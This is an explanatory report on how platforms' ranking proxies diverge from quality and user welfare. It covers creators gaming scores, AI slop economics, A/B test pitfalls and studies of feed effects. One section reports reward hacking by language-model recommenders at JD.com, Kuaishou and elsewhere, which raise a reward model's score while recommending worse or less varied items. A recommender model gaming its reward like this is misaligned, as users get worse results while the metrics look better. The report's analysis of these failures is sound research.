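Allen proposed ranking partly by PageRank, Google's original measure, which gives a website a high score if other high-scoring sites link to it. The Institute extended this measure to social media accounts. Among the listed items, 87% of those scoring between 0 and 2 failed the checks, and 93% of those scoring 3 or more passed. But nobody yet had a reason to game this score on Facebook. If it affected ranking, publishers would trade links, as they have long done to influence search engines.

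Facebook says its quality improved. In November 2022, Stepanov (2022) wrote in the company's *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022* that the lists had helped it make "demonstrable progress". Staff reportedly considered that quarter's lists free of low-quality content. But in *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3*, Allen found little change in the number of posts that failed the Institute's checks. Both accounts may be accurate, because Facebook and the Institute define low quality differently.

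One link on the same lists was a clear case of evasion. It redirected people arriving from Facebook and showed everyone else a minimal article without advertisements. A quality score calculated from that article would not reflect the redirect.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since started to act more directly against copying. It limits the reach of accounts that mainly repost other people's work and may stop paying them. Under Meta's guidelines in *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026), adding a border or captions to a video, or changing its speed, does not make it original. *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) reports that Meta acted against around 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025.

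In 2025, Meta removed more than 20 million accounts that impersonated large creators, and reports of such impersonation fell by 33%. Views of original Reels on Facebook roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Without the same figure for unoriginal Reels, we cannot tell how much of this growth came from the new rules and how much from Reels becoming more popular.

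### False reports

Users can game the controls too. With the weights that X published in August 2026, raising the predicted probability of a report by a tenth of a percentage point lowers a post's score as much as reducing the predicted probability of a like by 47 percentage points. False reports don't subtract from the score directly, but they can lower it if the model learns from them to predict that other people would report the post.

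Reports can also lead moderators or automated systems to remove posts and accounts. In December 2021, Meta said it had taken down a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual critics of the government.

One defence is to give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were correct. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that Facebook had begun to score users' trustworthiness between zero and one, partly because some people reported true news stories as false when they disagreed with them. If a platform weights each report by the share of the user's earlier reports that it upheld, a hundred reports from people who were upheld 5% of the time count as 5, and ten from people who were upheld 90% of the time count as 9. Facebook did not disclose exactly how its scores worked, since that would help people game them, so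 outsiders cannot check whether the scores treat users fairly.

### AI content made for payment

Generative AI has made it much cheaper to make posts for profit. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes creators who mass-produce AI images and videos, hoping a few will go viral and earn enough to pay for the rest.

Suppose that one video in a thousand gets a million views, the others get almost none, and the platform pays $1 per thousand views. The average video then earns $1. A creator who makes a thousand videos at $50 each loses $49,000. If each video costs 10 cents to make, the creator earns a profit of $900, even though almost nobody watched 999 of them.

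AI lets creators produce videos in large numbers. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people generate at least 6.2 billion AI videos a year. Most of that total comes from providers' published counts, and Grok Imagine, xAI's video generator, accounts for 3.8 billion. The paper's own monitoring of Sora and HeyGen supports only about 133 million. Many of these videos never reach a social platform. For comparison, people upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, or over 7 billion a year.

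*Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025) reports that Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in every country, 15,000 in all. It found 278 that contained only "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content made to attract views. Together they had more than 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year. An Indian channel about an animated monkey earned an estimated $4.25 million of that, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*.

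Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 videos it was shown as AI slop. This suggests that slop can do well when the system has no data on a viewer's tastes and has to rely on what holds other people's attention, though a single account without any history is weak evidence of what regular users see.

The largest platforms pay creators whose posts attract views and engagement. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, TikTok's creator programme required at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025 under a system that rewards engagement. Cinque describes "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China that post for supporters of One Nation, an Australian political party, without really knowing who leads it. Their method closely resembles that of the 2019 troll farms, except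 that Facebook now pays eligible creators directly for how well their posts perform.

### What the platforms changed

YouTube has mainly tightened its payment rules. In July 2025 it made explicit that mass-produced videos cannot earn money, and a year later it expanded the examples. YouTube now refuses to pay channels whose videos seem to come from a template or exist only to shock. It also won't pay for AI personas that pose as experts on health, law, finance or politics. Creators may still use AI if they add something of their own. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026), the company says it has changed only the guidance, not the policy.

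Enforcement did become stricter. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* reported that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had made fighting AI slop a top priority for the year. Around the same time, YouTube terminated 11 of the largest AI channels, and five others lost all their videos. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* puts the combined revenue of the 16 channels at about $10 million a year. That is under a tenth of Kapwing's estimate for its 278 channels, although both are outside estimates and may not be comparable.

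The crackdown has also hurt people who make videos themselves but don't appear on camera. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube's ranking now favours channels with visible hosts over these "faceless" channels. If so, YouTube is using a visible host as another proxy, which creators could easily game with AI-generated presenters. YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video feels like AI slop.

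In a letter described by Fortune (2026), more than 200 organisations argued that no policy on AI videos for children will be enough while YouTube pays the people who make them. Fortune also cites the campaign group Fairplay's finding that top slop channels for children had earned over $4.25 million a year. That figure matches Kapwing's estimate for the monkey channel alone, so the two may not be independent.

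Meta has concentrated on deception, announcing in December 2026 that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content that creators fail to label, and stop recommending repeat offenders to new people. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, notes that obviously unreal content, such as soap operas with animated fruit, needs no label. A slop producer can therefore comply without losing views by labelling the videos or making them less realistic.

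### Why honest creators follow

In the earlier model of honest and dishonest publishers, honest ones could not lie. Many tricks are open to everyone, however, and a standard economic model of a contest shows how competition spreads them. Suppose n identical creators share a pool of money, V, in proportion to their clicks. Each gets b clicks from ordinary work and can add x more through tricks, at a cost of c per click. Creator i's profit is:

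V × (b + xᵢ) / Σ(b + xⱼ) − c × xᵢ

In equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own x. Setting the derivative of profit to zero and making all creators behave alike gives:

b + x = V(n − 1) / (c × n²)

If the right-hand side is smaller than b, nobody uses tricks. Here are the results for ten creators, a pool of $10,000 and 100,000 ordinary clicks each:

| Cost per 1,000 extra clicks | Extra clicks per creator | Profit per creator | Profit of one creator who refuses |
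|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $5 | 80,000 | $600 | $581 |
| $1 | 800,000 | $200 | $122 |

When tricks cost $1 and every creator uses them, each still receives a tenth of the pool, so the tricks cancel out. Every creator would be better off if all of them stopped, but one who stops alone falls from $200 to $122. The platform records nine times as many clicks as before, so a floor on clicks that used to bind could now be slack, even though readers have gained nothing.

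In the model, countermeasures are also harder when extra clicks are cheap to produce. A classifier that detects and discounts a share d of the extra clicks raises their effective cost from c to c / (1 − d). The race in this example stops once that cost reaches $9 per thousand, so the classifier has to discount 44% of the extra clicks when they cost $5 per thousand, 89% when they cost $1 and 99% when they cost 10 cents. Cutting payments also works, but when extra clicks cost $1 per thousand, the pool would have to shrink from $10,000 to about $1,100, which would hurt honest creators too.

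A fixed pool is a simplification for platforms that pay per view, but creators there still compete for users' limited time. The model also leaves out viewers who stop coming back and creators who respond to competition by doing better work, either of which could make the outcome less bleak. Creators who post for pleasure and do not care about reach would have no reason to compete.

### A population of documents adapting to a ranking

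Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated such adaptation with language models. Their setting is AI search, in which a model finds documents and writes an answer from them, so there are no viewers, clicks or payments. They took documents from six fields, with 20 queries per field and five to ten documents per query, and ran the following cycle 20 times:

1. A language model ranks the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the ranks.
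2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of citations. It selects the five features that best predict success.
3. A second language model rewrites a random 29% or so of the losing documents to bring those features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions are to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. At every fifth round, a third language model scores all the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5.

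The documents move towards the winning features by design. Gao and colleagues tested whether resembling the winners would remain a sign of quality. They used a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the documents most like the winners were always the best ones, and 0 if there were no relationship. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Field | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
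|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The main effect was that the winning features became a weaker guide to quality. Their correlation with quality, already low, fell in all six fields, from an average of 0.12 to 0.05. Quality changed little; it fell most in books and rose in retail. The documents did not become much more alike either, although the "CH" in CHASE stands for "content homogenization".

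Invented facts explain little of this, since another model found them in only 3.4% of the 3,472 rewrites it checked. To test whether any rewriting would have the same effect, Gao and colleagues also ran the simulation in three fields with randomly chosen target features. The correlation then changed by +0.001 in retail (versus −0.047 in the main simulation), +0.014 in debate (versus −0.065) and −0.036 in news (versus −0.104).

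That comparison supports their explanation, but the measurements are noisy. Before any rewriting, the correlation for debate was 0.104 in the main simulation and 0.009 in the version with random targets. That gap is larger than the decline in question. For news, the correlation rose to 0.191 at round 15, then fell to 0.060 at round 20. The shared direction of change across all six fields is more convincing than the size of any single change.

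The simulated creators learn exactly which features the winners share, while real creators have to guess from incomplete data. But the simulated creators never plan ahead or respond to particular rivals, and the ranking model never changes. A platform that retrained its model or added new quality terms might restore some of the lost correlation, until creators adapted again.

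## How a platform's own models and tests exploit a proxy

A proxy metric can diverge from its goal even when no creator or user tries to game it. A ranking system searches thousands of items for the highest scores, and engineers test many possible changes to find those that do best. Some of the items and changes they select score well only because the score is wrong.

### Overestimated items

For example, a platform might have 90 ordinary videos with a true click rate of 10% and nine good ones with a true rate of 12%. Its prediction model is right on average, but it overestimates the rate by 3 percentage points for a third of each type and underestimates it by 3 points for another third. The platform shows the 33 videos with the highest estimates.

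| Videos | True click rate | Estimate | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 good | 12% | 15% | Yes |
| 30 ordinary | 10% | 13% | Yes |
| 3 good | 12% | 12% | No |
| 30 ordinary | 10% | 10% | No |
| 3 good | 12% | 9% | No |
| 30 ordinary | 10% | 7% | No |

The model predicts an average click rate of 13.2% for the 33 videos, but the true average is 10.2%, the same as for a random choice. It overestimated the click rate of every video that users see, and six of the nine good videos are not shown. Economists call this kind of overestimation the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

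Retraining corrects only part of the problem. Once users have seen the 30 ordinary videos, their clicks correct the model's estimates to the true rate of 10%. But the good videos it underestimated get no views, so there is no data to correct those estimates. New videos also keep arriving, and the model makes larger errors on them because it has little data. Engineers can reduce these errors by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average.

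The same errors can make a bound look satisfied when it isn't. If the platform checks a floor of 12% against predicted clicks, the 33 videos pass, although their true rate is 10.2%. The sponsored-listings system described earlier is open to this error because it checks its relevance floor against predicted purchases. Real purchases did rise in its A/B test, however. YouTube's ACT counts the actual likes users gave to the winning videos, so an inflated prediction cannot satisfy its floor.

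### Models that learn to raise a score

Some newer recommenders are language models that write the identifier of the next item to show. Engineers first train them to imitate users' past behaviour, then use reinforcement learning to make them choose items that a separate reward model scores highly. Errors in the scores then matter more, because training can steer the recommender towards them. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model can be accurate on average over past data while optimisation concentrates on the cases it overestimates most.

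The risk is greatest when a recommender produces unfamiliar output. According to *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), ranking models score such output unreliably, so the recommender can raise its reward without recommending anything better. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) adds that the past data is skewed towards popular items and items that earlier rankings showed.

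*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Chinese online retailer JD.com that generates three codes that together identify a product. In training, the model produced valid combinations that earned some reward but were irrelevant to the user. The team added a gate that sets the reward to zero when a relevance score is too low. The hit rate below is how often the model's 50 suggestions included a product the user chose.

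| Version | Reward for a single suggestion | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.103 | 71.9% |
| Without the gate | 0.107 | 70.2% |
| With the gate | 0.121 | 74.4% |

Without the gate, the reward rose by 4% while the hit rate fell, which Zou and colleagues call a clear sign of reward hacking. The case is mild, and slightly odd because the gated version earned even more reward than the ungated one. In a month-long live test, the gated version got 9.5% more clicks than JD.com's existing system, compared with 8.5% more for the version without reinforcement learning.

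In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Amazon data for beauty and sports products. The reward came from a model that predicts what a person with a given history will choose next. After training, the recommender put far fewer different products in first place across all users, a failure that an accuracy figure can hide.

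The reward for a product has two parts: its average score over all users, and the difference between that average and its score for the current user. If a popular shampoo averages 8 and scores 8.5 for Ana, while a lesser-known soap averages 5 and scores 7 for her, the full score favours the shampoo. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.5 for the shampoo and 2 for the soap, so the second part favours the soap. Li and colleagues trained separate recommenders on each part. The hit rate here covers ten suggestions.

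| Reward | Beauty: products ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: products ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Average only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Average subtracted | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| Average subtracted and rest rescaled | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

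The reward model could tell users apart, since it put 3,407 different beauty products first when it ranked them directly. The recommender probably learned to suggest products with a high average more easily than it learned individual tastes, because such products earn a good reward with almost every user. Keeping the recommender closer to its starting point, a common safeguard, barely helped.

For beauty products, the overall hit rate hardly changed, so a floor on it would not have caught the problem. But for users whose next product was of middling popularity, the hit rate fell by 9% to 56% across the four main versions of the experiment. The tests used only recorded data, so they don't show how real shoppers would have reacted.

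One way to avoid errors in a reward model is to reward real behaviour. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the company's earlier reward model as susceptible to reward hacking and introduces a reward based on watch time. The new reward compares how long a user watched a video with how long they watched others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter count as successes, and those the user explicitly disliked count as failures.

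When Kuaishou trained this system only on videos that its older recommender had chosen, watch time rose by 1.05%, but comments fell by 4.98% and video views by 0.90%. Watch time had no prediction error here, but it was still a proxy, and raising it reduced other kinds of engagement. When Kuaishou added videos that the new system had chosen to the training data, watch time rose by 0.65% and comments by 6.39%. So a large part of the damage came from the training data, not from rewarding watch time.

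Kuaishou has been more cautious with phone notifications. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain that naming a celebrity or giving a specific number often makes people much more likely to click. They explored reinforcement learning but warn that it can amplify the bias toward such details until notifications no longer match the facts of the video, though they don't measure how often this happens. For now, one model generates several notifications and another selects the one with the highest predicted click rate. Where this system replaced the existing notifications, the click rate rose by 14.08%, but Kuaishou's daily users rose by only 0.067%, so even a large gain in clicks may do little for retention.

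A higher reward may also have no visible effect on users. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a live test in which a system that had improved on some reward scores produced no significant change in engagement. A later version limited training to cases where the reward model seemed reliable, and it raised the main engagement metrics by 0.27% to 0.43%. The two tests ran in different weeks, so the comparison is rough.

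A campaign to help users cut back can also train a model to increase their use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) studied a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, which aimed to reduce late-night use. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is that the campaign made the system promote content it would not normally have tried, people turned out to want this content, and the model learned to recommend more of it.

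### Changes that win short tests

Launch tests usually last one or two weeks, so they favour changes whose benefits appear before their harms. A team that tries many ideas and keeps whatever raises its metric within two weeks will accumulate such changes, even if it doesn't intend to.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the Facebook users without most quality terms could view about 0.4% more posts after a month, yet be less active than other users after two years. Suppose that removing the quality terms makes each user view 0.5% more posts but also drives away an extra 0.1% of the remaining users every month. Total views, relative to the ordinary feed, are then:

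after 1 month: 1.005 × 0.999 = 1.004

after 24 months: 1.005 × 0.999²⁴ = 0.981

The gain of 0.4% becomes a loss of 1.9%, and the change starts to do harm after about five months. A two-week test would probably miss this, because only one extra user in 2,000 would have left by then. If 90% of users normally remain active over two weeks, the test would need more than five million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in departures.

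YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos followed the opposite pattern. It lowered watch time at first but later raised it, so a two-week test with a guardrail on watch time could easily have blocked the change. Cunningham and colleagues rely on leaked documents and a journalist's book for the Facebook case, and on a YouTube executive's account for the other. They don't say how large Facebook's two-year decline was, and two cases cannot show how common such reversals are.

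*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more on the advertisements, which looked relevant by comparison. The bug therefore looked like a success when measured against two of Bing's main long-term goals, its share of all searches and its revenue per search.

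To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, and queries per session are ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they are giving up. Sessions per user, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, is a more useful measure because satisfied people come back more often. Someone who goes from ten sessions of two queries each to nine sessions of 2.5 makes 12.5% more queries but returns less often. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judges experiments. They also advise against raising revenue without a constraint on metrics like this one, which amounts to a guardrail.

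Longer or larger tests don't always solve the problem. Kohavi and colleagues found that extending an experiment did not make the results for several of Bing's key metrics more precise. A larger test can even make matters worse if the team considers only the proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, simulated such decisions, where the "north star" is the outcome the company wants. In one simulated setting, where a change's effects on the proxy and on the north star have a correlation of 0.8, a change that does nothing for the north star passes 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. The pass rate increases because the larger test is better at detecting real rises in the proxy, including those that don't improve the north star.

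### Checking a proxy against past experiments

A correlation across users is poor evidence for a proxy. People who like a search engine may both search more and return more often, but making them search more won't necessarily bring them back. Past A/B tests are more informative because each one measures what a deliberate change did to the proxy and to the long-run outcome. A proxy is useful if the changes that raised it also tended to raise the outcome.

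Chance can still create a false correlation. If one group in an A/B test happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its clicks and its later visits will look better, even if the change had no effect. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, illustrate this with simulated tests. The true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of only 0.2, but the random errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance. The expected correlation between the measured effects is then:

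(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

The proxy looks more than twice as good as it is. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the random error within each test and use a statistical model to remove its influence. Chou splits each test's users into two halves and compares the proxy in one half with the outcome in the other, so the random error in one half doesn't affect the other.

Tripuraneni and colleagues, who work at Google, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

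quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects, noise is the variance of the proxy's measurement error, and signal is the variance across experiments of the true effects on the proxy. The best proxy depends on the size of the test. In an invented example, return visits have an r of 0.8 but are hard to measure, with noise eight times the signal in a small test. Clicks have an r of 0.5, with noise half the signal. Return visits then have a quality of 0.27 and clicks 0.41. In a test with 16 times as many users, the noise is a sixteenth as large, and return visits have the higher quality, 0.65 to 0.49.

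The Google team applied the method to 307 A/B tests on a large recommender. The team combined three metrics chosen by experts, using weights that depended on the size of each test, and evaluated the result on tests it had not used to set the weights. In the table, sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric changed significantly. The agreement score counts tests in which the metric and the long-run outcome both changed significantly in the same direction, subtracts those in which they moved in opposite directions, and puts the result on a common scale.

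| Metric | Sensitivity | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Metric 1 alone | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 alone | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 alone | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The improvement over the earlier method is modest, and even the best quality is low. By the team's formula, which assumes normally distributed effects that average zero, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured proxy and the true outcome move in the same direction only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Companies normally act only on statistically significant results, for which the two should agree more often.

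*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023), from another Google project, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments. The more often a metric changed significantly, the less closely it tended to follow the long-run outcome. The team looked for combinations of metrics in which neither sensitivity nor agreement with the long-run outcome could improve without reducing the other, and found proxies eight times as sensitive as the north star metric. However, they measured the long-run outcome as the north star's average over the last seven days of an experiment, so a proxy could pass this check and still miss a reversal that takes two years, like Facebook's.

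When a company can measure the outcome itself, but only imprecisely, it can combine the outcome and the proxy in a weighted measure. At Netflix, Chou studied 15 A/B tests with 50 changed versions, using clicks as the proxy for "plays". About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays. The best weighting put all the weight on clicks in tests with fewer than about two million users per group. It gave plays 48% of the weight at five million and around 90% at 25 million. Fifteen tests are not many for estimating such weights, and the method assumes that future changes will resemble past ones.

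### Checking groups of users separately

A proxy can work on average and fail for some users. More watch time might be a good sign among newcomers but a sign of fatigue among heavy users, who may soon leave. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score that takes this into account:

score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C is the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the long-run outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which both moved in the same direction. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-run outcome.

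Amudala tested the method on two public datasets. Criteo's comes from an advertising trial, with visits to a site as the proxy and conversions, such as purchases, as the outcome. KuaiRec's comes from a short-video app, with early engagement as the proxy for total watch time or retention. These are the results for the best proxies:

| Dataset | Simulated A/B tests | C | D | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
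| Criteo | 50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| KuaiRec | 30 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Launch decisions based on these proxies matched decisions based on the long-run outcome 98.4% of the time on average. But launching everything would have done just as well, because the long-run outcome favoured a launch in all 50 Criteo tests and in 29 of the 30 KuaiRec tests. Choosing the proxy by correlation alone gave the same decisions.

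A more serious problem with the Criteo result is that its 50 "experiments" are random slices of one trial, so the advertising has the same expected effect in each. The correlation across slices, 0.42 before rescaling, therefore mainly reflects shared noise, which the Google method tries to remove. Amudala acknowledges that simulated tests lack the variety of real ones. The paper also cites a Netflix study of 200 real A/B tests, in which predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with results after 63 days in 95% of cases. Launch decisions based on those predictions had a precision of 79%, so about one in five recommended launches was not supported by the 63-day results.

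The fragility rates may also be too high. Amudala compares each group's proxy with the outcome for everyone, so a group counts as fragile even if its own long-run outcome fell along with its proxy, in which case the proxy was right. With many small groups, some will move in the wrong direction by chance, and the method does not correct for this. A better check would compare each group's proxy with that group's own outcome, then repeat the comparison on experiments that were not used to identify the group.

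All of these methods learn from changes that a company has already tried. Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that theirs may fail when conditions change quickly. The same problem arises when teams start to optimize for a proxy, because they may then try changes unlike any in the past data. A degradation experiment, in which the company deliberately makes its product worse for a small group and checks whether the metric falls, can cover some of these cases. Zito and colleagues consider this reasonable but hard to do at scale. Bing's bug was an accidental experiment of this kind, and both queries and revenue rose instead of falling.

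## What experiments and internal studies show about harm

A proxy can pass all of these checks while the feed does harm, because the checks only compare the proxy with the outcome the company wants, usually retention. People may keep returning to a feed that misleads or angers them. Critics of engagement ranking tend to make three claims together: that it shows people worse content, that it makes them worse off, and that minimum engagement requirements stop platforms from fixing either problem. Each claim could be true without the others. A feed might contain angrier posts without changing how anyone feels a month later, and a company might reject a useful fix for reasons unrelated to engagement.

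### Angrier posts and less reliable ones

Hostile posts are shared widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which users shared posts about the poster's political opponents roughly twice as often as posts about the poster's own side. The study doesn't show that ranking causes this, since people who follow angry accounts would share angry posts on any kind of feed.

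*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to account for whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the team collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

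| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
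| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 means that a random tweet from the ranked feed is angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. With a difference of 0.05, it would be angrier about 51% of the time. All the differences in the table remained significant after a correction for the 26 outcomes tested, and ratings by GPT-4, a language model, differed in the same direction.

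Participants liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed by taking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The simulation is only a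 rough guide to what a real platform could do, because it had so few tweets to choose from and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them.

The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranked feed included posts from accounts people didn't follow, so the comparison mixes the effect of ordering posts with the effect of adding those posts.

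Facebook had found something similar by asking users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, were more likely than average to count as bad. This is a correlation, since reach depends on what people share as well as on ranking. The wording of the question also matters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former employees have said that Facebook chose that wording because the answers matched other measures of misinformation.

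The main evidence on the other side comes from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues. During the 2020 US election, they moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ordinary feed to a chronological one for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. If views fell in proportion to time spent, Facebook users still saw about 36% more untrustworthy content in total (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36).

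This experiment doesn't show whether engagement ranking itself protects people from untrustworthy sources, because the ordinary feeds also contained quality terms, such as penalties for posts that fact-checkers had marked as false. Suppose that 5% of the posts in a chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, that ranking by engagement alone raises this to 8%, and that adding quality terms lowers it to 3%. Moving people from the ordinary feed to the chronological one would then raise the share from 3% to 5%, even though engagement ranking on its own makes the feed worse. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need another group whose feed used engagement without quality terms.

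The same caution applies to Twitter's long-running chronological holdout, whose members saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than other users.

The Facebook results also fit the Twitter audit better than they first seem to. Facebook's chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources, but it contained less uncivil language, as Milli and colleagues would predict. Whether a feed has become worse can therefore depend on whether one is more concerned about incivility or untrustworthy sources.

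In a later study of X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that hundreds of users would see in 2023 under the algorithmic and chronological settings. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%, respectively.

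### Effects on the people who use the feed

Evidence that ranking makes people worse off is harder to find. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. This fits the pattern mentioned earlier, in which ranking changes usually move well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

Effects that small are easy to miss. An experiment needs survey answers from about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. But some null results come from very large samples. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with users who had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were the same size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an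 effect as small as 0.018 standard deviations.

Specific outcomes are easier to change than general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but well-being did not change. Staff at one platform said they could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers but found it quite difficult to increase general well-being.

Most of these experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues tested whether starting to use a ranked feed has a different effect from stopping. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people in each group had to switch. The table compares those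 who switched with those who stayed, in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.014) | −0.06 (0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.016) | +0.04 (0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.026) | 0.00 (0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.007) | +0.01 (0.773) |
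| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.004) | +0.02 (0.453) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 (0.824) | 0.00 (0.883) |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (0.344) | +0.01 (0.632) |

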